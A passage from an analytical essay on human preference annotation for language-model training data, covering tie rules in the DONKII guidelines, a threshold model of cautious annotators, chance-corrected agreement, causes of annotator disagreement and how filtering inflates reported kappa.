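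If two instances ask for a poem about autumn, the label should be a tie even if the annotator strongly prefers the one that doesn't rhyme, because other readers could reasonably prefer rhyme. An annotator who suspects a factual error but isn't sure should also record a tie. For example, one Alpaca instance gives the average air pressure in a person's lungs as 4 to 7 centimetres of water. Weber-Genzel and colleagues list this as a factual error, but an annotator who only suspects that it's wrong should still record a tie.

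These are the only two of the eleven rules without an example, so annotators have to decide how personal a preference must be. An annotator who prefers a concise answer might regard that preference as taste or as a judgement of quality, so two annotators could prefer the same instance for the same reason but record different labels.

The guideline for Super-NaturalInstructions has the leniency rule but no subjectivity rule. Many of the dataset's tasks have fixed answers such as "yes" or "no", so personal preference matters less in judging them.

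Neither guideline explains when to use the label "I don't know". Since doubt about an error already leads to a tie, the label may be for pairs that an annotator can't judge at all, such as two programs in an unfamiliar language. But an annotator who knows nothing about lungs could reasonably choose either a tie or "I don't know".

### What a tie can mean

A tie under these rules can mean that the annotator saw no difference that matters, as with the two lists of synonyms. It can also mean that the annotator suspected an error but wasn't sure, or clearly preferred one instance for personal reasons.

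Someone who reads the labels later can't tell these cases apart, although each calls for a different response. The synonyms need no further work. Looking up the figure or asking a doctor would help with the lungs. No reference book can settle which poem is better, but asking fifty more readers might show that most share the annotator's preference.

Separate labels for "no difference", "unsure" and "personal preference" would keep this information. More generally, *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each item, along with the label. Usually they don't, so the reason for the label is lost. In DONKII, giving a reason was optional.

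Annotators can give a reason for a preference without disclosing that it reflects their taste. The instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of labelled response pairs, required annotators to justify each preference in a sentence or two and to avoid first-person statements such as "I think that...". This makes the explanations more uniform, but an annotator who simply likes short answers has to present that liking as a fact about the response.

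### A model of a cautious annotator

A simple model shows what leniency does to the labels. Suppose A is slightly better than B, by 0.5 on some scale of quality. Each annotator perceives this difference with a random error, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The annotator chooses A if the perceived difference is above a threshold t, chooses B if it is below −t, and otherwise records a tie. The probabilities are

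$$P(A) = 1 - \Phi(t - 0.5), \qquad P(B) = \Phi(-t - 0.5), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(A) - P(B)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A forced choice corresponds to a threshold of 0. At a threshold of 1, an annotator chooses A 31% of the time, chooses B 7% of the time and records a tie 62% of the time.

The table gives the results for several thresholds. The agreement figures are for two annotators who have the same threshold and make independent errors.

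| Threshold | Labels that choose a side | Share of those that are correct | Exact agreement | Tie-discounted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 69% | 57% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 76% | 39% | 62% |
| 1 | 38% | 82% | 49% | 72% |
| 2 | 7% | 91% | 86% | 93% |

Leniency makes the remaining choices more accurate but leaves far fewer of them. In 1,000 labels, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 removes about 242 wrong choices and 383 right ones. This can be a good trade for someone compiling a list of known errors, because a wrong choice puts a good instance on the list. It is a less attractive trade for someone studying small differences in quality.

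Exact agreement first falls, because the labels spread over three options instead of two, then recovers once most labels are ties. Tie-discounted agreement rises throughout, even though the annotators are no better at perceiving the difference. Researchers who report only tie-discounted agreement could raise it just by telling annotators to be lenient.

In the model, a single tie is also poor evidence that two instances are equal. At a threshold of 1, annotators record a tie 68% of the time when there is no true difference and 62% of the time when the difference is 0.5. They miss large differences much less often. If the true difference is 2, they choose the better instance 84% of the time and the worse one about 0.1% of the time.

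DONKII also requires a unanimous preference, which makes the procedure stricter. With a true difference of 0.5 and forced choices, three independent annotators would all choose the same example on 36% of pairs, and 92% of those unanimous choices would be correct. With a threshold of 1 instead of forced choices, 99% of unanimous choices would be correct, but the annotators would all choose the same example on only 3% of pairs.

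The annotators ended up unanimously preferring one example in about half of the 300 Alpaca pairs. Either many of the differences were much larger than 0.5, or the annotators' discussions produced much of the agreement.

### Agreement when most labels are ties

Frequent ties also change what a given percentage of agreement is worth. Suppose two annotators agree on 70% of pairs. If they use only two labels, A and B, equally often, they would agree on 50% by chance, so

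$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.40$$

If 80% of each annotator's labels are ties and the rest divide evenly between A and B, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.66}{1 - 0.66} \approx 0.12$$

An annotator who marked every pair as a tie without reading any of them would match one of these annotators on 80% of pairs. The two would have a tie-discounted agreement of 90% but a kappa of 0.

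Leniency can lower or raise kappa, depending on the true differences within the pairs. If every pair has a true difference of 0.5, with A better in half of them and B better in the other half, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 lowers kappa from 0.15 to 0.05. If instead half the pairs have no difference and the other half have a difference of 3, again split evenly between A and B, the same change raises kappa from 0.50 to 0.60, because annotators can give most of the equal pairs the same label instead of guessing.

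The leniency rule therefore seems to work best on data where errors are either obvious or absent. It works less well when most differences are small but real, as may happen when two versions of the same model answer the same prompt.

### What passed the test in DONKII

More than half of the known errors from Alpaca are noise, and fewer than a tenth are errors of fact or arithmetic. This is roughly what one would expect from a lenient guideline. In one noisy instance, a request for an essay about public transport has "No input required." in its input field. Annotators can see this error at a glance, and hardly anyone would call it a matter of taste. But to reject a false statement, they have to know or find out that it is false, and if they are still unsure, they should record a tie.

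The explanation may also be that Alpaca contains more noise than false statements, or that the volunteers who cleaned it found noise more easily because they relied partly on automatic rules. Fact-checking a sample of the tied pairs would help show how many errors the leniency rule left out.

The mix matters because the best error-finding program barely beat chance on noise but did much better on factual errors, where its average precision was 55.7%, compared with 29.8% for a random order. If leniency removed mostly factual errors, the benchmark probably understates how useful the program would be for finding false statements.

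Another group of annotators might also have compiled a different list. Three postdoctoral researchers and a master's student labelled the DONKII data. All were between 25 and 40 and native speakers of Russian or German. Since even this uniform group sometimes disagreed, Weber-Genzel and colleagues called for a discussion that includes more kinds of people.

The leniency rule and the requirement for unanimity exclude such disputes. The known errors are therefore those that a small group of similar people could all accept as errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also left toxicity, hallucinations and safety to more specialised work, although people may disagree about toxicity and safety even more than about the errors in the dataset.

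### How often people record ties

Annotators record far fewer ties when the instructions discourage them. For *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected human labels to test automatic judges of instruction-following. They recruited 16 people who had passed a qualification test and got four labels for each of 1,752 response pairs. Annotators could record a tie only when the responses were indistinguishable in quality, and 4.9% of their labels were ties.

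The last of the five questions that HREF's annotators considered was which response they preferred aesthetically, for example when choosing between two poems. An annotator who clearly prefers one poem should choose it under the HREF guideline but record a tie under DONKII's subjectivity rule.

The guidelines also differ on small errors. In another HREF example, the task is to find the average of 1, 3, 5, 6 and 9, which is 4.8. The responses are 5 and 4.75, and annotators should choose 4.75 because it is closer. Under DONKII's rules this would probably be a tie, since both answers are wrong and neither is clearly worse.

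Ties are more common on Chatbot Arena. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) examined pairs of models with at least 200 decisive (non-tie) votes. The median tie rate was 11.4%, and a tenth of the pairs had rates above 22.9%. Among pairs in which neither model won more than 60% of the decisive votes, the median was 21.1%. This fits the threshold model, in which smaller differences lead to more ties.

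In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found much higher tie rates, roughly 30–40%, in three collections of votes from the same platform. They also found that ties had little to do with how close the two models' overall ratings were. Ties were slightly less common only among the most unequal tenth of match-ups.

These findings don't necessarily conflict. Lee used the votes between two models to measure how closely matched they were, while Tang and colleagues used ratings based on each model's votes against all its opponents. The collections contain different models, and researchers may also count ties differently. Some voting sites have a separate "both bad" option, and not counting those votes as ties would lower the tie rate.

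Ties seem to depend more on the prompt than on the models' ratings. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Votes were 37% more likely to end in a tie on prompts that scored 0 for difficulty, and 35% more likely on prompts that scored 0 for subjectivity. If someone asks for the capital of France, for example, both models will probably give the same correct answer.

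On the most subjective prompts, voters were more likely than usual to choose a winner. Tang and colleagues suggest that creative tasks may produce stronger reactions. Annotators who followed DONKII's subjectivity rule would instead record ties on the prompts where people feel most strongly.

Even under the same instructions, people use ties at very different rates. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements, some annotators never recorded a tie, while one recorded ties for 25.7% of their labels. In the model above, this means each person has their own threshold.

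The annotators who recorded more ties also agreed less with the group's overall ranking. The paper attributes this to excessive ties hiding real differences in quality. That may be right, but ties also provide less information for a ranking, so these annotators' rankings would be noisier even if they were just as perceptive. In either case, it would be useful to publish each annotator's tie rate along with the average.

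### Why annotators prefer opposite responses

When annotators have no subjectivity rule, differences in taste can appear in the data as disagreements. *Diverging Preferences* examines these disagreements in two datasets with several labels for each response pair. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs as a tie, a slight preference or a significant preference. For each of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, three to five people rated the two responses individually from 1 to 5. Zhang, Wang and colleagues converted these ratings to preferences, counting a difference of 1 as slight and a larger difference as significant.

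A pair counted as having diverging preferences if annotators preferred opposite responses, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The strongest disagreements, with significant preferences on both sides, were more common in HelpSteer2 (15% of pairs) than in MultiPref (11%).

The datasets' methods may explain part of the gap. Someone who rates two responses separately can give both a 4, which counts as a tie, even if they would prefer one in a direct comparison. The public version of HelpSteer2 also left out the pairs with the most disagreement. The researchers restored them for this study, but anyone using only the published labels would underestimate how often people disagree.

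The researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and developed ten categories of causes. Three of them then independently labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset. Their agreement on the exact set of causes had a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. The percentages in the table add up to more than 100 because a pair could have several causes. The last column shows how an annotator would probably label such a pair under DONKII's rules.

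| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Probable label under DONKII's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% | Equal, if both outputs are correct |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% | Equal |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Equal |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Equal |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Equal |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% | No specific rule |
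| Refusal because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% | No specific rule |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% | No specific rule |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% | No specific rule |
| Errors | 14% | 24% | The output without the error is better |

Length was the most common cause in both datasets. In one example, the question is whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses this in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. People prefer longer responses on average, but individual preferences vary a lot.

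Annotators disagree about technical level for a similar reason. Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum mechanics, can both be accurate, but one may suit a physics student and the other someone new to the topic. The large difference in refusals is probably due to the prompts, since MultiPref includes some from a dataset about harmful requests.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The table supports this, since errors played a part in at most a quarter of the disputed pairs. But the researchers inferred the causes by reading the responses, and two long answers will nearly always differ in length or layout. It would help to know whether the pairs that people agreed on differ in these ways just as often. If they do, length and layout may not explain much of the disagreement.

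Opposite labels can also appear when everyone has the same taste. In the threshold model, annotators differ only because of random error. With a true difference of 0.5, if four annotators had to choose a side, at least two would give opposite labels for 76% of pairs. At a threshold of 1, this would still happen for 17%. The rate of opposite labels alone therefore can't show how much tastes differ, although small random errors are less likely to explain significant preferences on both sides.

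*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement, distinguishes systematic variation, such as a stable preference for short answers, from random variation, such as slips of attention. Having the same people judge the same pairs again would help to separate the two. The survey cites one study in which annotators were inconsistent about 25% of the time, so random variation is probably too common to ignore.

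Taste is partly shared. Lyu and colleagues measured how often one annotator's label matched the most common label among the other three. For writing tasks, such as a poem about tacos, the rate was 66.3%, almost the same as the overall rate of 67.0%. Random choices would have matched about 48% of the time overall. A rule that treated every choice between poems as a tie would therefore discard some preferences that many readers share.

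Annotators agreed least on open questions such as "Do tomatoes contain MSG?", at 59.5%. Always choosing the shorter response to these questions matched an annotator's choice 61.6% of the time, slightly more often than another annotator did.

### Keeping disagreement or setting one standard

Whether to preserve these differences depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, researchers encourage people to give their own views, much as in a survey, while in prescriptive annotation they write one view into the guideline and ask everyone to apply it.

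They illustrated the contrast by having 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Twenty people said whether they personally felt that each post was hateful. Another twenty applied detailed guidelines about hate speech. The last twenty answered the same question as the second group, but with only a short definition to guide them.

| Instructions | Percentage agreement | Kappa |
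|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

(This is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators.) The detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement, while a definition alone produced no more agreement than asking for personal opinions. Disagreements within those two groups also tended to be about the same posts, which suggests that people with only a definition fell back on their own views.

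Having all annotators follow a single written standard has practical advantages. A company that moderates posts needs its model to apply the same policy to everyone, even if its annotators would have written different policies. Disagreements between annotators are also easier to interpret, because either someone misapplied the standard or the standard needs work. People outside the project can also read the standard and object to it.

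Someone still has to choose the standard, and minority views can disappear in the process. The guideline will also have gaps, which annotators will fill with their own judgement. The experiment shows only that people applied the detailed guidelines consistently, not that the guidelines captured hate speech better than people's own views did.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe how a very precise standard can go wrong. Researchers at UCLA classified television programmes by how violent they were, paying close attention to agreement between annotators. Agreement was high, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would have made.

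Kraus and Kroll recommend treating disagreement according to the task. If people are counting how often a name appears in a document, there is one right answer and any disagreement means someone made a mistake. If they must draw on their own beliefs and experience, for example to decide whether a remark is sexist, researchers should expect different answers and keep them. Tasks such as saying what an unclear picture shows fall in between, because a guideline can define them well but they still contain real ambiguities.

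DONKII's pairs include all these kinds of material. Checking whether an output has the two letters that an instruction asked for is as objective as counting words. It is less certain whether an instruction is too vague to follow, and choosing the better of two poems is mostly a matter of taste. Weber-Genzel and colleagues set one standard for errors and excluded taste. They didn't set a standard for taste or record what people preferred.

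That is sensible for finding errors, since nobody should delete a good poem just because three researchers disliked it. It would be a poor choice for training a reward model, which is supposed to learn what people like. But keeping the individual labels isn't enough by itself, because reward models trained in the usual way tend to score disputed pairs almost as decisively as undisputed ones.

Preserving disagreement also requires many more annotators than most projects use. Röttger and colleagues estimate that getting a representative picture of people's views on one item takes dozens of annotators, if not hundreds. They mention a study that collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 items.

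Four labels can misrepresent how much users disagree. Suppose 70% of users prefer response A and 30% prefer B. The chance that four randomly chosen users all prefer the same response is 0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴, or about 25%, so about a quarter of such pairs would look undisputed. If 80% prefer A, four annotators would still split evenly about 15% of the time.

As with layout, a reasonable compromise would be to ask a separate question about taste. Annotators could first apply a detailed standard to decide whether either output contains an error, with "unsure" as a possible answer. They could then say which output they personally prefer, without being expected to agree with one another.

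Asking many people the second question about every pair would be expensive. Annotators for HREF took about three minutes per label and earned $16 an hour, so twenty labels would cost about $16 for one pair and $160,000 for 10,000 pairs. Even then, the estimated share of users who prefer A could be off by about 20 percentage points. It would make more sense to start with a few annotators and collect extra labels only for the pairs where they give taste as their reason.

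## What experiments show about guidelines and reliability

To test directly whether a guideline makes preference labels more reliable, researchers could randomly assign annotators to a short or a detailed guideline, have them label the same response pairs independently, and compare how often people in each group agree. This experiment would be easy to design, but nobody seems to have published one on human preference labels.

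The best substitute evidence comes from experiments on hate speech in which researchers varied the guideline and kept the texts the same. Studies in which people judge the same material twice are the next best. They don't test guidelines, but they show how much inconsistency a guideline would have to overcome. Agreement figures from separate projects are the weakest evidence, because the annotators, the material and the scoring all change along with the guideline.

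### Experiments on other kinds of label

In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, kappa was 0.78 with detailed guidelines and only 0.15 with a short definition. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017) also suggests that a definition alone does little to improve agreement. Before judging tweets, 25 people read Twitter's definition of hateful conduct and 31 did not. Agreement was very low overall, with an alpha between 0.18 and 0.29. The definition did change some answers, as people who had read it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% in the other group.

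Breaking the judgement into smaller questions may help more. In a pilot for *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020), one group decided whether comments were hate speech under the definition in Malta's criminal code. Another group labelled simpler features, such as whether a comment was negative, whether it targeted a minority and whether it contained a threat. The researchers then derived a yes-or-no verdict from these labels. Agreement (kappa) was 0.69 for the derived verdicts and 0.54 for the direct ones.

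*Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) reports that specific criteria made annotators of 400 tweets more consistent. But when only one of two annotators had the criteria, the pair agreed less than two annotators without criteria did, and their kappa was negative. The criteria therefore seem to have changed both what people were judging and how carefully they judged it.

I would be wrong to assume that preference labels respond in the same way.

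Annotators labeling hate speech give a yes or no about one text, while those labeling preferences often weigh several qualities of two texts. The hate speech results probably apply best to narrow criteria, such as whether an output has the requested format, and least well to questions like "Which response is more helpful?"

Wording could also matter, even when two guidelines mean the same thing. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 10 freelancers score answers under paraphrased versions of the same instructions. At least three people scored each of 650 items, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.80. But the researchers normalised their measures to run from 0 to 1, and if they rescaled kappa from its usual range of −1 to 1, the ordinary value would be 0.60. They also cite earlier work in which paraphrasing a guideline lowered kappa from 0.81 to 0.72.

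Language models were more sensitive to wording than people were. Kappa was 0.89 when a model scored the same items repeatedly with one prompt, but across paraphrased prompts it averaged 0.40 in one of the paper's summaries and 0.24 in another.

*To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024) compared guidelines that researchers wrote in one attempt with guidelines that annotators had refined over several rounds. On six text classification tasks, a language model's agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.1 to 0.5 higher with the refined guidelines. The comparison is biased towards the refined guidelines because the people who supplied the human labels had followed them. A model given different rules would match those labels less often even if its rules were just as good.

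### Generic instructions in two formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev varied the task instead of the guideline. Two annotators judged each of 720 pairs of responses, both by comparing the responses and by rating them. The instructions were deliberately generic, although all 33 annotators had an hour of training. The table shows how often the two annotators agreed in each format.

| Task | Same label | Soft agreement | Weighted kappa |
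|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two responses | 59% | 81% | 0.40 |
| Rating each response | 54% | 86% | 0.38 |

Soft agreement leaves out only the pairs on which the two people preferred opposite responses. These made up 19% of pairs for comparisons and 14% for ratings. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that neither format gives more reliable labels, and the nearly equal kappas support this.

The study had no group with a detailed guideline, so it can't show how much the generic wording reduced agreement. A kappa of 0.40 isn't unusually low for this kind of work. Chang and colleagues gave annotators a written definition of a single criterion and got an average of 0.35, though on long conversations that may have been harder to compare.

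The annotators had large disagreements on mostly different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two annotators' scores were at least three points apart. They divided the number of items that were ambiguous in both formats by the number that were ambiguous in each format, and the harmonic mean of the two results was 0.25. If each format had 100 ambiguous items, 25 items would be ambiguous in both.

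They infer that difficulty depends more on how researchers set up the task than on the individual items. That may be so, but chance could also produce a small overlap. Suppose 300 of the 720 pairs are contentious, and each has a 30% chance of producing a large disagreement whenever two people judge it. Even if the format never changed, each round of labelling would flag about 90 pairs, and about 27 of these would appear in both rounds, for an overlap of 0.30.

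*Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024) found that crowd workers agreed on 57.3% of labels when they compared two messages, but only 44.2% when they scored messages individually. Agreement was much higher in a second round, after workers had completed a tutorial with nine examples and explanations of the right answers. This suggests that training by example may help, but the researchers also used the tutorial to select workers, so better workers may explain some of the improvement.

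### Do people agree with themselves?

Two annotators can disagree because they have different standards or because neither applies a standard consistently. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistency within individual annotators. They used two datasets of scores on a 100-point scale. People rated chatbot responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms, so the results are about ratings, not choices between responses.

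The researchers used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 19.9% of these pairs were inconsistent, compared with 35.7% in PluriHarms. The researchers then sorted 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM, in which the prompt and response were identical, into four types.

| Type | What it means | Example | Cases |
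|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no real opinion but answers anyway | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or careless reading affects the score | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
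| Genuine preference | The person has a real view that hasn't fully settled | Agreement with a claim about people who lead insurrections scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

The 57% classed as non-attitudes is a share of the 44 inconsistent cases, not of all annotations. Ghafouri and colleagues also sorted these cases partly by content. They treat unstable scores for a routine greeting as non-attitudes, and unstable scores for a debatable question as constructed preferences. Their finding that the type of content predicted the type of inconsistency therefore follows partly from their definitions.

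PluriHarms compared scores for prompts that meant much the same but used different words. The scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in more technical language. All 281 cases came from only three pairs of prompts, so the percentage could be quite different for other prompts.

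Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. When the researchers split annotators at the median for consistency, the less consistent half gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 will look very consistent, so the filter may favour severe raters as well as careful ones. Removing annotators at random would also flip some verdicts, so the 18.6% should be compared with that rate.

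Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency is more than noise that would average out over many labels or that a better statistical model could absorb. They say that the errors in PluriHarms lean in one direction, and that a missing opinion needs different treatment from an unstable one. In response to the objection that annotators weren't paying attention, they note that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that personal characteristics explained little of the variation. In response to concerns about the cost of repeating questions, they say that even a small set of repeats would be informative.

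They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in other datasets, or whether filtering out inconsistent annotators improves a reward model. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. A guideline might help most when annotators interpret the same word differently, a problem that repeating questions can't detect. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, each can answer consistently while disagreeing with the other. Defining the word could make their labels agree more often.

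In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

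With 75 comparisons, the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 77%. The gap between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance, since only 29 of the first choices were slight. Still, these people judged answers to their own questions, so they didn't have to guess what another user wanted.

The result helps put agreement between annotators in perspective. Ignoring the option to call two responses about the same, suppose a person has a stable preference and records it correctly with probability p each time. The chance of giving the same label twice is

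$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. Two people with identical preferences and the same error rate would also agree only 68% of the time. The 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's contractors could therefore reflect ordinary inconsistency as much as differences in taste. The people in the retest were told to choose the response they preferred overall. More specific criteria might have made their choices steadier, but the study didn't test this.

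### Comparing published agreement figures

Projects that publish agreement figures often use weighted kappa. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used quadratic weights, which square the distance d between two annotators' labels:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average observed } d^2}{\text{average } d^2 \text{ expected by chance}}$$

On a scale from −3 (A is much better) to 3 (B is much better), opposite strong preferences are 6 points apart and count as 36, the square of the distance. Opposite slight preferences, −1 and 1, are 2 points apart and count as 4. Ratings of 1 and 3 also count as 4, even though both annotators prefer B and disagree only about how much better it is.

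*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used this scale without a zero to encourage annotators to look for small differences instead of avoiding a choice. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) allowed two kinds of tie and used an unweighted kappa. The table compares these projects with others, using unfiltered labels.

| Labels | Possible answers | Measure | Agreement |
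|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu evaluation | A, B or tie | Tie-discounted agreement | 0.72 |
| MultiPref | Slight or significant preference, or tie | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 ratings | A score from 1 to 5 for each response, converted to a preference | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2 preferences | Three strengths of preference, or "neither response is valid" | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.489 |
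| Sencar and colleagues | A, B, tie or "both fail" | Fleiss' kappa | 0.142 |

The Tülu figure comes from a human evaluation of a family of openly published models, in which researchers and students judged about 120 pairs twice. It looks much higher than the others mainly because it isn't corrected for chance. If a fifth of the labels were ties and the rest split evenly between A and B, random labelling would score 0.52. The corrected agreement would be (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.42.

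The two HelpSteer2 rows are the easiest to compare because they use largely the same responses and the same measure. Annotators rated both responses and then chose between them. Agreement was higher for their direct choices (0.489) than for the preferences derived from their ratings (0.389). This suggests an advantage for direct comparison that Dsouza and Kovatchev didn't find. But the format wasn't the only difference, because annotators couldn't record a tie when choosing directly, whereas equal ratings counted as a tie.

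The prompts and the models that wrote the responses could explain much of why MultiPref's figure is lower, so the gap doesn't show that its annotators were less careful. Weighted kappa tends to be higher when a dataset contains many pairs with large differences in quality, because the disagreement expected by chance is then larger.

### Three experts with the same guideline

Sencar and colleagues' low kappa is striking because the annotators were senior scholars who had helped develop the standard they were applying, a framework based on Islamic ethics, theology and law. Each scholar judged responses to 150 prompts in three comparisons between models, without knowing which model had written which response.

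The written guideline listed six criteria in rough order of priority: factual correctness, consistency with the framework, faithfulness to the prompt, completeness, quality of reasoning and overall usefulness. Annotators were to treat invented quotations, citations and statistics as especially severe errors. They were to choose "tie" when both responses were good and "both fail" when both were inadequate.

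The guideline also required the scholars to ignore Markdown markers and judge only the content. This resembles DONKII's formatting rule, but it also deals with a practical problem, because the scholars read the responses in a spreadsheet that showed the raw markers, while users would normally see the formatted text. The experiment had no versions without markers for comparison, so it can't show whether the scholars managed to ignore them.

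Longer responses won more often, but preferring them didn't necessarily violate the guideline. Completeness was one of the criteria, and the framework called for context and an account of scholarly disagreement, which both add length.

Some of the disagreement came from different thresholds for failure. In one comparison, the first scholar chose "both fail" for 32.0% of prompts, while the other two chose it for 6.0% and 5.3%. Given how often each used the four labels, the first and third scholars could have agreed on at most 60% of prompts. A clearer definition of an inadequate response might have helped, perhaps with examples of borderline cases.

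Overall, though, all three scholars preferred the model trained on responses that the experts had written or approved to the one trained without them, by 35.3% to 7.3%, 58.0% to 14.0% and 60.7% to 22.0%. Labels that are too inconsistent to settle individual pairs can therefore still be good enough to rank two models. Kappa was lowest, at 0.036, when the scholars compared two models that had both trained on the experts' responses and were probably much closer in quality.

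### How filtering raises agreement

Some projects report much higher agreement because they calculate it after removing labels that disagree. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, for example, each pair usually had three to five labels. The researchers kept the three closest together, then removed the 10% of pairs on which even these were more than two points apart. If the labels were −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair would be removed.

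This raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. The researchers then removed pairs whose average preference rounded to zero (22% of the remainder). Kappa rose to 0.878, even though the annotators were no more reliable than before.

Filtering like this can produce a high kappa even from random labels. Suppose three annotators ignore the responses and each choose one of the six preference labels at random, so that their kappa is 0. Of the 216 possible combinations of three labels, 60 span no more than two points. If researchers keep only these, the average squared distance between two annotators is 1.47, while chance would predict 8.6. Kappa is then

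$$1 - \frac{1.47}{8.6} \approx 0.83$$

Removing the combinations that average to about zero raises it to 0.86, close to the published figure.

The real labels were clearly not random. About 90% of the pairs passed the first filter, compared with 28% of the random pairs in this example, although more random pairs would pass if the researchers could choose the closest three of five labels. The pass rate and the unfiltered kappa of 0.489 are therefore better evidence of reliability than the final kappa of 0.878.

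Agreement also rose in other projects after they removed some of their data. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.791 over several stages of filtering, which removed about half of all annotations. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the comparisons with the largest disagreements, kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.64.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a kappa of 0.890 across more than 40,000 pairs and attributes it to the combination of strict recruitment, quality control and filtering. Because it doesn't report agreement before filtering, we can't tell how much recruitment and quality control contributed, or how much the guideline did.

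The dataset hints that training can affect labels in ways that a guideline doesn't control. Scale AI's annotators, who worked on general, science and coding prompts, often said that one response was clearly better. Annotators managed by another company, Translated, worked on prompts in languages other than English and more often recorded slight preferences. *HelpSteer3-Preference* suggests that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to make stronger judgements, and that the multilingual prompts may have been easier because they came from an older collection.

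Neither explanation fits all the data. The coding prompts came from the same older collection, yet produced strong preferences. Scale AI also managed the annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, whose labels clustered around zero. The company may have changed its annotator training between the two projects, or the responses may have differed more in the later one. Giving the same pairs to both groups of annotators would help settle this.

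### Discussing labels or keeping them independent

Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose discussion for DONKII because even their expert annotators had missed crucial details when working alone. Suppose each of three annotators has a 60% chance of noticing an error. Working alone, all three will notice it only 22% of the time, but there is a 94% chance that at least one will notice it and can then point it out to the others.

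The same calculation shows why the final labels can't be used to estimate independent agreement. Two of these annotators working alone would give the same label 52% of the time, or 82% of the time if each had a 90% chance of noticing the error. After a discussion in which everyone accepts a colleague's discovery, agreement is 100% in both cases, so the final labels no longer show how likely each person was to notice the error.

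They also don't show why someone changed a label. An annotator might have checked a calculation and found the mistake, or might have given in to a more confident colleague, in which case discussion could spread an error instead of correcting it. If researchers saved each person's first label and the reason for any change, they could measure independent agreement and still benefit from the discussion.

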